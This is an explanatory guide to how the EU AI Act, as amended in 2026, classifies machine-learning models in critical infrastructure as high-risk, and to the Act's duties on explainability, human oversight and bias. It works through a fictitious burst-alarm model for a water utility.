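# Explainability and fairness under the EU AI Act for machine-learning models in critical infrastructure

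## The law, the models and the running example

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most AI systems fall outside its detailed rules, but high-risk AI systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk systems include some of the machine-learning models that help to run water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Among other things, the Act requires that the staff who use these models can interpret their outputs and that developers look for and reduce harmful bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and referred to below as the 2026 amendment, changed several of the Act's rules and postponed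 the ones that matter most for infrastructure.

### What the models do

A machine-learning model is a program that relies on settings fitted to past data instead of rules written by an engineer. Infrastructure operators use such models to forecast demand, spot faults and leaks in sensor readings, and estimate which transformer or pipe will fail soon so that a maintenance crew can go there first. A few models recommend or carry out control actions, such as closing a valve or shifting load.

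Evidence on how widely operators do this comes mostly from electricity. *How AI Is Shaping EU Electricity Grids* (Curro, Andreadou and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), presents data from distribution system operators, the companies that run local grids, on how they were putting the AI Act into practice. Over 60% of the operators already used AI in core grid operations and nearly 90% knew of the Act, according to *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids*, ATA Insights' notice for a webinar with three of the report's authors. Operators that know of the Act may still be unable to show compliance with it.

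In a typical use, the Milan grid company Unareti feeds past consumption and weather data into models that forecast the load on the city's grid, so that it can anticipate critical situations, as the industry association Eurelectric describes in *A2A Group (Unareti)* (2026). Forecasting is the most mature use of the technology. The trade publication Enlit, summarising an EU expert paper, reports that only the models for load and for renewable generation had reached the top of the nine-step scale of technology readiness. Control is at an earlier stage. The JRC's *AI and the energy sector* describes the Centre's own work on neural networks that would recognise which electric cars are plugged in at a charging site and manage their charging to support the grid.

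In water networks, the best-studied task is leak detection. Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2024) find in their survey, *Challenges, Methods, Data*, that machine learning is increasingly used to detect anomalies, because it requires less knowledge of the network than traditional engineering methods. Locating the leak still relies mostly on hydraulic calculation. In a typical detection method from the survey, which its developers tested on British data, a neural network forecasts the pressure, and the system raises an alarm when the measured pressure differs too much from the forecast.

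### How the AI Act works

The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* describes the Act as essentially product-safety legislation, which explains much of its structure. Much like the manufacturer of a gas boiler, the developer of a high-risk AI system must show before selling it that it meets set requirements, supply instructions, and act if a defect appears later. The Act does not settle who pays when something goes wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but the paper notes that if a faulty AI system damages the grid itself, the owner has to rely on national liability law.

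The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Its high-risk rules, the ones that matter for infrastructure, apply only to an "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that learns its limits from years of readings infers in this sense, but a pressure alarm that rings below a limit set by an engineer does not.

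The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring, which have little to do with pipes or cables.
- **High risk:** systems that carry the detailed duties.
- **Limited risk:** systems such as chatbots, whose providers or deployers owe people transparency, for example by telling them that they are dealing with a machine.
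- **Minimal or no risk:** everything else. Commission guidelines that the Florence School of Regulation quotes expect the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as lifts or medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the infrastructure named above. A safety component is, roughly, a part that protects people or property, or endangers them when it fails. If a network model is high-risk, it will usually be because of Annex III.

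### Provider and deployer

The Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a water company buys a leak detector from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the water company is the deployer. The provider has more duties. It is responsible for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for use, and the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation.

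A utility that builds and uses its own model is both its provider and its deployer. It becomes the provider when its data team hands the model to the control room for real operation, because it has then developed a system and put it into service. No sale is necessary, since the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for the developer's own use. The utility is also the deployer because it uses the system.

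Eurelectric (2025) asked the Commission to confirm whether a company that uses a high-risk system internally becomes both its provider and its deployer. As the definitions are worded, the company is both if it built the system itself, but only the deployer if it bought the system.

Under Article 25, a buyer can also become a provider later if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original supplier then ceases to be the provider of that system, but under the 2026 amendment it must still pass on technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A utility that plans to adapt a general forecasting tool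 for safety purposes should therefore read the supplier's terms first.

Joint development raises a similar problem. Monti reports that in June 2026, 48 European organisations joined AI.Grids, an initiative to develop open-source AI for grid operators. An operator that trains such software on its own network and runs it under its own name very likely counts as a provider, even if others wrote most of the code.

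### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to **2 December 2027**. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I by a year, to **2 August 2028**. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, for instance, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to attend to their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened this duty, and they now have to take measures to support that understanding.

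The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act applies mostly indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A pump with a built-in AI protection function would normally fall under them.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For an infrastructure model under Annex III, the start date is 2 December 2027. All units of a given type and model are judged by when the first one was placed on the market or put into service. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells its first leak detector in October 2027 may still sell the identical detector in 2029 with no new duties. If it redesigns the detector significantly in 2029, it must comply in full.

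The word "design" is hard to apply to machine learning because operators retrain models as the network and its customers change, whereas a valve stays the same for years. Neither Article 111(2) nor the recital that explains it states whether retraining the same model on new data counts as a significant change. A utility that relies on the exemption therefore needs a record of what it changed and when.

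The exemption also ends for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by **2 August 2030**, even if the design has not changed. This rule plausibly covers a municipal water department. It is less clear whether it covers a company that a municipality merely owns, because the amendment does not define "public authority". Such a company would be prudent to plan for 2030.

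### Explanation and fairness

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. The standard example is a short decision tree, which could raise an alarm if the night flow has risen above its usual level and the pressure has fallen at the same time. An engineer can check each step and immediately see that the tree will miss a burst in a zone where the flow meter has failed.

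Nobody can do this with a black-box model. A neural network may combine hundreds of readings through many thousands of numerical settings, and the engineer learns nothing useful by inspecting them one by one. Even a simple model is a black box to the buyer if the supplier keeps its workings secret.

Engineers can produce an explanation by running a separate calculation on the trained model. One common type, called an attribution, divides the model's output among its inputs. It might attribute most of an alarm to a fall in pressure at a single sensor, which an engineer can compare with the network map. The model itself remains as opaque as before. The explanation is a simplified account of the model, and it can misrepresent how the model produced an alarm even when the alarm is correct.

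Vaquet and colleagues give three reasons for wanting explainable models in water networks. Explanations support public acceptance, let experts combine their own knowledge with the model, and help with verification when it is unclear how a black-box model will handle new data. The European Commission also links explainability to fairness, because it is hard to tell whether a decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage when nobody can find out why the system reached it.

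Fairness here means equal treatment of people. Statistical bias means systematic error, which does not always make a model unfair. A demand forecast that is 5% too high every day is biased, but if the error is the same in every district, no district is worse off than another. A leak detector may have the right error rate for a city as a whole and still be unfair because it misses far more leaks in districts with few sensors. If those districts are also the poorer ones, poorer residents wait longer for a repair crew. The Act's duties on bias concern errors with this sort of consequence, namely those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

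It is less settled what equal treatment should mean for a utility's customers. Vaquet and colleagues ask for reliable service across districts with different populations. A 2025 report listed among the JRC's publications notes that the EU has no common framework for energy justice and proposes one that attends to disadvantaged and underserved communities.

### The burst alarm

One example, the burst alarm, serves for all the calculations from here on. It is a model that flags pipe bursts from pressure and flow readings in a water utility's network. **Both the utility and its numbers are fictitious.**

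The utility supplies 100 zones and observes them for 1,000 days. One zone on one day is a zone-day, so there are 100,000 zone-days. Of these, 200 have one burst each and the other 99,800 are normal.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone-days with a burst | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Normal zone-days | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

The model flags 180 of the 200 real bursts, a detection rate of **90%**. It also wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 normal zone-days, a false-alarm rate of **1%**.

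Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when bursts are this rare. The model is right on 98,982 zone-days, or about 99%, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right on 99,800, or 99.8%, and would find no bursts. Leak-detection researchers therefore judge a method by the trade-off between the two rates, as Vaquet and colleagues explain, and often also by the delay before detection and the volume of water lost.

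After a burst alarm, someone still has to work out whether the cause is a burst, a faulty sensor or an open fire hydrant, find the location, and repair any burst pipe.

The example also simplifies reality in an important way by fixing the number of bursts at 200. Vaquet and colleagues note that reliable records of what happened in a network are usually unavailable, and that even the starting point of a small leak is hard to establish, so much of the research uses simulated networks. A real utility can count only the bursts that somebody found, so a reported detection rate of 90% would mean 90% of known bursts, and the true rate could well be lower.

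## Deciding whether a model counts as high-risk

An infrastructure model is high-risk under Annex III if the answer to the first four of these questions is yes and the answer to the last is no:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. Does it help to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity?
3. Has the member state designated the operator as a critical entity?
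4. Is the model a safety component?
5. Does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?

The fourth question causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) ("the draft classification guidelines") give the fullest guidance on all five questions. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow the guidelines.

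According to the privacy-software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so operators have to work with the draft. They should use it with some care, because it dates from May 2026, before the 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component in July.

### The system, its purpose and its sector

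A model that has learned from past readings is an AI system, so the first question is usually quick to answer. The later questions depend on the model's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission warns that a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its examples and advertising promote them. If a provider presents a general tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose.

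A utility that builds its own model writes this description itself. It should do so before putting the model into service, because a high-risk model must comply from that moment.

The European Commission reads some of the sectors in Annex III more broadly than their names suggest. In its reading, the supply of water includes waste water, and the supply of electricity includes generation, storage and demand response as well as the grid. Heating means district heating and cooling, and digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public telecommunications networks. The Commission excludes oil, the specifically nuclear parts of nuclear power plants, and companies that distribute drinking water only as a minor part of a business in other goods.

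### Whether the operator is a critical entity

Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each member state lists the operators whose services society most depends on. States had to draw up their first list by 17 July 2026, and must notify each operator within a month of listing it. The European Commission's guidance of September 2025 encourages states to consider how large and how likely a disruption would be, and to give particular weight to risks that could spread to other sectors or countries.

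In the draft classification guidelines, the Commission treats a model as high-risk only if the operator using it is on a list of designated operators. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the same system falls outside the high-risk rules when an operator without the designation uses it. For example, a burst detector could be high-risk in a large city but not in the next town.

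Suppliers may not know which of their customers are on the list, and operators do not have to tell them. The European Commission suggests that a designated operator can require a compliant system in its tender documents, and that suppliers can choose to build to the high-risk standard for all customers.

An operator that has not been designated should not rely too heavily on this condition. The Commission infers it from the AI Act's cross-reference to the directive, and a court could disagree. Annex III does not mention designation. The Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any facility or network necessary for an essential service, whether or not its operator has been designated. An operator could also be designated later, since member states must review their lists of designated operators at least every four years.

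### What makes a model a safety component

Under Article 3(14), as amended in 2026, a component is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function", or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Both phrases were in the original Act. The amendment added that a component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to protect people and property by preventing or reducing risks.

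According to recital 7 of the amendment, the old wording could extend the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The legislators therefore made the safety function depend on the purpose the provider sets, and excluded systems that serve only user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

A new Article 6(1a) turns this exclusion into law, and Article 6(1b) limits it. A system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is a safety component even if its purpose is only to save money. Suppose a water company uses a model to run its pumps when electricity is cheapest. The model has no safety function, but if a bad schedule could empty the tank that feeds the fire hydrants, and nothing else would stop that from happening, Article 6(1b) makes the model a safety component.

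Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect either people and property or the "physical integrity of critical infrastructure", but that the infrastructure does not need in order to work. Its examples include systems for monitoring water pressure and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres, since a data centre can run without a fire alarm. The recital excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

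### Where the draft departs from the amended law

In the draft, the European Commission accepts an infrastructure model as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection that would be dangerous to ignore
- preventing physical harm
- controlling or limiting it
- mitigating its consequences
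- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

The Commission ties nearly all of these to directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity, but the amended Article 3(14) does not mention directness or physical integrity. A model that is meant to protect people from contaminated water has a safety function under the article even if the pipes are never in danger. Recital 55 also lists protecting people as an alternative to protecting the infrastructure.

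A larger gap is that the Commission's draft treats an infrastructure model as a safety component "only if" it performs one of the six functions, which leaves out models that perform none of them but whose failure would be dangerous. This was already hard to reconcile with the old definition, and it is harder now that Article 6(1b) repeats the dangerous-failure test as a separate rule. Article 6(1a), however, strengthens the draft's exclusion of models that merely optimise. An operator can reasonably rely on that exclusion if it has also considered what happens when the model fails.

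The European Commission's draft interprets the same definition in its chapter on regulated products, where failure includes missed detections, false alarms, loss of availability, gradual drift and late outputs. The danger has to be more than theoretical. A model can endanger people by blocking a protective response, for example, but purely financial loss, minor service degradation and inconvenience do not count.

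### The Commission's examples

The draft contains examples for each kind of infrastructure. The table lists nearly all of them.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensor in a pressure-monitoring system; prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Cameras, radar and drone control that protect a site's perimeter; anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical functions | Demand forecasts; forecasts of grid imbalances; cybersecurity monitoring; quality checks on meter installation; outage warnings to the control centre; anomaly detection that an operator checks |
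| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance for pipelines, where separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Control of traffic lights according to traffic; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges; use of live water levels in lock management; live translation between control centre and drivers | Traffic-flow analysis that does not itself change the traffic controls; predictive maintenance as one of several safety measures |
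| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Prediction of network load; network optimisation; handling of trouble tickets |

The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives the same examples but omits most of the sector headings, so the gas pipeline example follows the water examples and looks like one of them. McCann FitzGerald list it under gas, as the draft does.

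The empty cells are not evidence that every gas model is exempt or that every water model is high-risk. An AI system that shuts a gas valve when it detects a dangerous leak would clearly perform a safety function.

Some of the Commission's reasons are hard to reconcile with each other. It excludes the patrol robots because they only detect problems, although it lists detection among its six safety functions. It excludes road maintenance models partly because the system can function without them, but recital 55 treats this as a normal feature of a safety component. The Commission accepts this for the bridge detector, which it compares to an emergency button. It is also unclear how a translation tool protects the physical integrity of a road.

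### Anomaly detection on either side of the line

The electricity examples matter most to anyone with a monitoring model. Anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if an operator checks the anomalies and they only add information to the operator's decision. A model that warns the control centre of a coming outage is also not high-risk, even though the operator may respond by switching loads.

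The operator's check cannot distinguish these cases, because a model that "supports" a decision also leaves the decision to a person. The European Commission also states in the same draft that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so cannot take it out of Annex III. The importance of the function does not distinguish them either, because an operator who switches loads after an outage warning is deciding how to distribute load.

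Timing explains part of the difference. The Commission's description of the exempt anomaly detector begins with outputs that help improve future grid operation. A model that engineers consult once a month to plan upgrades has only a remote connection to any accident. Timing does not explain the treatment of the outage warning, which is useful only if it arrives before the outage.

The presence of other protection explains these classifications better. The Commission describes the outage warning as one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation. It gives similar reasons for exempting the gas pipeline model and the demand forecast, and tells operators to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. The same explanation fits the bridge detector, which is high-risk because a dangerous load might otherwise go unnoticed until the bridge collapsed. Safety is the relevant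 criterion rather than the ability to function, since a data centre can function without its fire alarm but may not be safe.

A workable test is therefore whether something else will catch an event the model misses before anyone is hurt or property is damaged. The Commission does not apply this test to the outage warning. It correctly notes that a false warning does not cause an outage, but it does not address missed warnings. If the control centre depends on the model, a missed outage could leave a hospital or a water-pumping station without power. The exemption is therefore sound only where other protection works without the model, and the operator should be able to prove that it does.

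### The exception in Article 6(3)

A model that meets all the conditions so far can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider decides whether this exception applies, but the European Commission wants it read narrowly, because it is meant for models that do not materially influence the decision.

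The Commission limits the exception for preparatory tasks to general background, such as a search tool that finds the relevant manual. A model that evaluates the particular case or recommends what to do about it does not qualify. Of the four exceptions, this one is the most tempting for the provider of a monitoring model, because an engineer always looks at the alarm before a crew digs up the road. But adding a human approval step does not qualify a system for the exception, and neither does splitting it into several modules that look harmless separately.

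The exception never applies to a model that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or economic situation. A leak model that works from zone meters does not profile people, but one that analyses individual households' consumption to judge their behaviour might.

McCann FitzGerald are probably right to expect the exception to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network almost by definition does more than clerical work. The exception may still help with minor modules that are genuinely separate, such as one that converts inspection reports into a standard format.

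### Classifying the burst alarm

The burst alarm is an AI system because it learned from past pressure and flow readings how to tell a burst from a normal day.

**Infrastructure.** It monitors the distribution of drinking water, which the draft expressly includes.

The example assumes that the member state has designated the utility as a critical entity. Without that designation, the draft would put the burst alarm outside the high-risk rules at this point.

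**Safety component.** A burst main can flood homes and wash away the ground under a road, and a loss of pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes. According to the utility's documentation, the burst alarm is meant to find bursts early enough to limit such harm. This is a safety function under Article 3(14), and it fits the first of the Commission's six functions. The alarm also closely resembles the pressure sensor in the table and the pressure monitoring in recital 55.

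The best argument against this conclusion is a comparison with the outage warning. Like that system, the burst alarm does not act by itself, and a control-room engineer decides what to do. The engineer's role does not affect classification, but a backup could. If the utility also had conventional alarms that reliably caught the same bursts just as early, it could argue that the burst alarm was only one precaution among several.

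The fictitious utility has no such backup. Over the 1,000 days, the burst alarm misses 20 of the 200 bursts, or one every 50 days on average. The utility then usually learns of the burst from a resident who sees water in the street, after the damage has begun. Because the control room relies on the alarm, a miss delays the protective response, so the alarm very likely also qualifies by dangerous failure.

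If the utility used the model only to reduce the cost of lost water, and independent alarms covered dangerous bursts, the model would probably fall outside the high-risk category under Article 6(1a). Rewriting the documentation would not be enough to change the classification, because Article 6(1b) depends on the consequences of a failure.

No exception applies to the burst alarm. It assesses a particular zone on a particular day, and its output determines where the engineer looks, so its task is neither procedural nor preparatory. There is also no earlier human decision for it to improve or compare.

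The burst alarm is therefore high-risk, and the later sections treat it that way. Anyone who disagrees would have to show that other protections prevent harm when the alarm misses a burst.

### The route through regulated products

A model that falls outside Annex III can still be high-risk under Article 6(1). The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Those laws cover pressure equipment, gas appliances, radio equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, so an operator may well buy such products. Designation as a critical entity is irrelevant here, and the exception in Article 6(3) does not apply.

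The European Commission illustrates the safety part of the test with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion to save energy is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire. One that only adjusts the heating schedule to the household's habits is not, because a malfunction would at worst leave a room cold or raise the bill.

The 2026 amendment added that a third-party assessment does not count if the product needs it only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a smart meter does not become high-risk just because its radio transmitter needs a third-party assessment for interference. If a system is high-risk by both routes, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

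### The dispute over scope

Eurelectric, which also objects to the Act's paperwork, favours a narrow definition of a safety component. The argument for a narrow definition is proportionality, as in recital 7. A grid company may run dozens of forecasting models, and an error in almost any of them could indirectly contribute to a power cut. But protective relays will still disconnect a faulty line when the demand forecast is wrong. If all these models counted as high-risk, the company would spend much of its effort on them even though other equipment already limits the effects of their errors, and it might keep an older, less accurate method to avoid the extra work.

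Some researchers criticise the definition for leaving out uses such as demand-side management, in which a company shifts or reduces its customers' consumption to relieve the grid. The draft supports their reading. Demand response is on the European Commission's list of electricity services, so a model used for it is in the right sector, but it will usually fail the safety test because its purpose is to use the grid efficiently.

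A model that chooses which electric cars to charge more slowly might pick those in the same poor district every evening. This puts nobody in physical danger, so the model would not be a safety component. Nor would a tool that checked it for this unfairness, because the Commission excludes components that only prevent non-physical harm, including infringements of rights. The high-risk duty to look for bias would therefore not apply. That might change if the model could switch off electric heating during a freeze, since its failure could then endanger health.

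The critics are right about fairness, because a test for physical danger is a poor way to find models that treat customers unequally. But stretching "safety component" to cover slow car charging would make the definition even less predictable. It would be more suitable for the Commission to add uses to the list in Annex III, which it reviews every year. It can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if the uses meet the conditions in Article 7. The EU's 2026 roadmap on digitalisation and AI in energy is a policy plan and cannot amend Annex III, so it does not change the classification.

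### What applies to a model outside the definition

A model that is not high-risk is still subject to the Act's prohibitions and to data protection law. Article 4 also requires employers to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The amendment also allows the provider or deployer of an ordinary model, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct the kinds of harmful bias that the high-risk duties cover (Article 4a(2)). The processing must be strictly necessary, with safeguards that include restricted access and deletion afterwards. The article creates no duty to look for bias, but it could help the electricity company in the car-charging example find out whom its model disadvantages.

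A provider that relies on the exception in Article 6(3) must write down its reasons and register the model in the EU database before the model goes on the market or into service. A market surveillance authority can ask for this assessment, overrule it, and impose penalties if it finds that the provider misclassified the model to avoid the rules. A model that was never within Annex III does not need this registration. Its owner would still be wise to keep a short record of the reasons, including any evidence that backup protection works, and to review it whenever the model's purpose, the backup or the operator's designation changes.

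## What the Act requires on explanation and on bias

From 2 December 2027, the provider of a high-risk model such as the burst alarm must design it so that the control room can interpret its alarms, and must examine the model's data for harmful bias. The Act doesn't specify an explanation method, fairness measure or minimum score, so the provider must choose these and be able to defend the choice.

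The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text with additions in green and deletions in red. Anyone who reads it without the colours could mistake deleted passages for current law, such as the old Article 10(5) on sensitive data, which the new Article 4a replaces.

The articles and annexes are binding. The recitals explain the legislators' intent and can help a court interpret an unclear article, but they cannot add duties. Several articles contain qualifiers such as "where applicable", which affect how much a provider has to do.

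### Outputs that the deployer can interpret

Under Article 13(1), a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use ...". Recital 72, in the 2024 text from the Council of the EU, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are. Providers would do well to aim for this broader understanding, but of the two provisions only Article 13(1) is binding.

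Interpreting an output requires more than knowing how the model reached it. The burst alarm rang 1,178 times, and 180 of those alarms (about 15%) were real bursts. An engineer who has read only that the detection rate is 90% may assume that each alarm is 90% likely to be a burst, and will then misjudge every alarm, however good its explanation. One sentence in the instructions for use would prevent this mistake.

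Article 13(3) lists what those instructions must contain. The items that matter most for explanation and bias are:

- the accuracy that the provider measured, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change it (point (b)(ii))
- where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" (point (b)(iv))
- when appropriate, its performance for specific persons or groups (point (b)(v))
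- when appropriate, specifications for the input data (point (b)(vi))
- where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately (point (b)(vii))
- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers to interpret outputs (point (d))

"Where applicable" in point (b)(iv) most naturally means that a provider must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only if the system has that ability, and the point does not require anyone to build it. But Article 13(1) has no such qualifier. If the control room needs explanations to make sense of the alarms and the system provides none, the system fails Article 13(1) even if its instructions are complete.

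Point (d) also lacks the words "where applicable", so the legislators seem to have assumed that every high-risk system would include some technical means of helping staff interpret it. That could be simple, such as a chart of the zone's pressure next to the alarm.

### Staff who can interpret, disregard and stop the model

Article 14(4) concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that they can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

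- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- correctly interpret its output
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)). If an engineer needs a manager's approval to dismiss an alarm and the manager is asleep, the utility has not given the engineer the necessary authority, even if the software has a dismiss button.

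An engineer can in principle easily disregard the burst alarm, because it controls no valves. Missed bursts are harder to deal with, because there is no alarm to override. The duty to make the model's limitations understandable therefore matters as much as the power to override. An engineer who knows that the model performs badly when a flow meter fails can monitor that meter's zone by other means.

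### The technical documentation

The provider also has to explain the model to the authorities. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include, as applicable, the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

The last phrase is hard to apply to a neural network, because the Act's definition of training data uses "parameters" to mean the settings that a model learns, and a list of those would help nobody. A sensible provider will document which inputs generally influence the output most, and by how much. This explains the model as a whole in a way an inspector can use.

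Annex IV also requires an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures to help deployers interpret its outputs. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to making a provider justify its choice of explanation method, or its decision to use none.

No article or annex names an attribution method or any other explanation technique, and none prohibits black-box models. But Article 8(1) limits the provider's choice, because compliance takes into account the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If comparable leak detectors routinely show which sensors contributed to an alarm, a provider whose product shows only a red zone on a map will struggle to defend it as sufficiently transparent.

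### Is there a duty to explain single outputs?

A global explanation describes how a model generally behaves, while a local explanation accounts for a single output, such as an alarm in one zone. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether Articles 13 and 14 require local explanations. Much of that debate concerns the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which the adopted Act has superseded.

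*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) linked both proposed articles to explainability, which it interpreted as a means of complying with the rest of the law. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) took a stronger view. It treated the instructions for use as an explanation that must be given in advance, and the phrase "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14(4)(c) as an explicit reference to explainable AI.

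*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues that the proposed Act might indirectly require local explanations. The proposal never mentioned them, but it required that overseers could correctly interpret the system's output, and understanding a particular output generally requires a local explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), however, concludes that there was arguably no obligation to explain high-risk systems at all, because the proposed Article 13 left open what interpretability requires technically.

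The legislators then changed the wording on which these arguments rested.

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| What overseers must understand | "Fully" understand capacities and limitations | "Properly" understand the relevant ones |
| Interpretation tools | To take into account "in particular", along with the system's characteristics | To take into account "for example" |
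| Instructions for use | No item on explaining outputs | Two items on explaining and interpreting outputs, "where applicable" |
| Affected people | No right to an explanation | A right under Article 86, with exceptions |

*Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) concludes that the amendments weakened explainability and turned interpretation under Article 14(4)(c) from a requirement into a possibility. The final text only partly supports this. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example, but the provider must still enable overseers to interpret the output correctly. The new items in the instructions for use also count against the paper's conclusion.

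*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) claims that the Act sets no precise threshold for explainability and does not refer to explainability explicitly. The first claim is still correct. The second fits the 2021 wording that the paper quotes better than it fits the final Act, which mentions information relevant to explaining an output. The paper also predicts that other laws will make explainability a requirement in practice, but this prediction relies partly on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

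*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), which is based on the amended Act, proposes a card that presents the explanation of an individual decision in an accessible form. It suggests that such cards could help providers satisfy Article 13. The wording of Article 13 supports this suggestion, since it allows providers to use local explanations to comply but does not require them.

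The final text therefore contains no general duty to explain every output. A provider may still owe local explanations if staff cannot interpret an output correctly without them, which depends on what the staff have to decide. About 85% of the burst alarms are false, so the engineer mainly has to decide which ones need a crew. An experienced engineer may see at once what is wrong if the screen shows the zone's pressure and flow curves. But if it shows only that the model has combined hundreds of readings and found a burst, the engineer has no good basis for disregarding the alarm. In that case, the provider has probably not met Article 14(4), even if the instructions state every error rate correctly.

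The provider could reply that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow staff to rely on general performance figures. This is a good answer if staff can quickly check an output another way, but not if they have to dig up a road to check it. No court has had to decide the question, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

### The duty to look for bias

Article 10 regulates the data on which a provider trains, validates and tests a model. Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine these data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified. The 2021 proposal required only the examination.

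For infrastructure, the most important of these effects is harm to health and safety, because Article 10(2)(f) covers it even if the people affected do not belong to any group that discrimination law protects. For example, if the burst alarm misses more bursts in zones with few sensors, residents there face a greater risk of flooding and contaminated water.

The duty to mitigate covers only biases that the provider has identified, so a provider that searches carelessly may find nothing to correct. An assessor should therefore ask how the provider searched for bias, even if it reports finding none. For example, comparing only the city's average error rates from year to year would not reveal a difference between districts.

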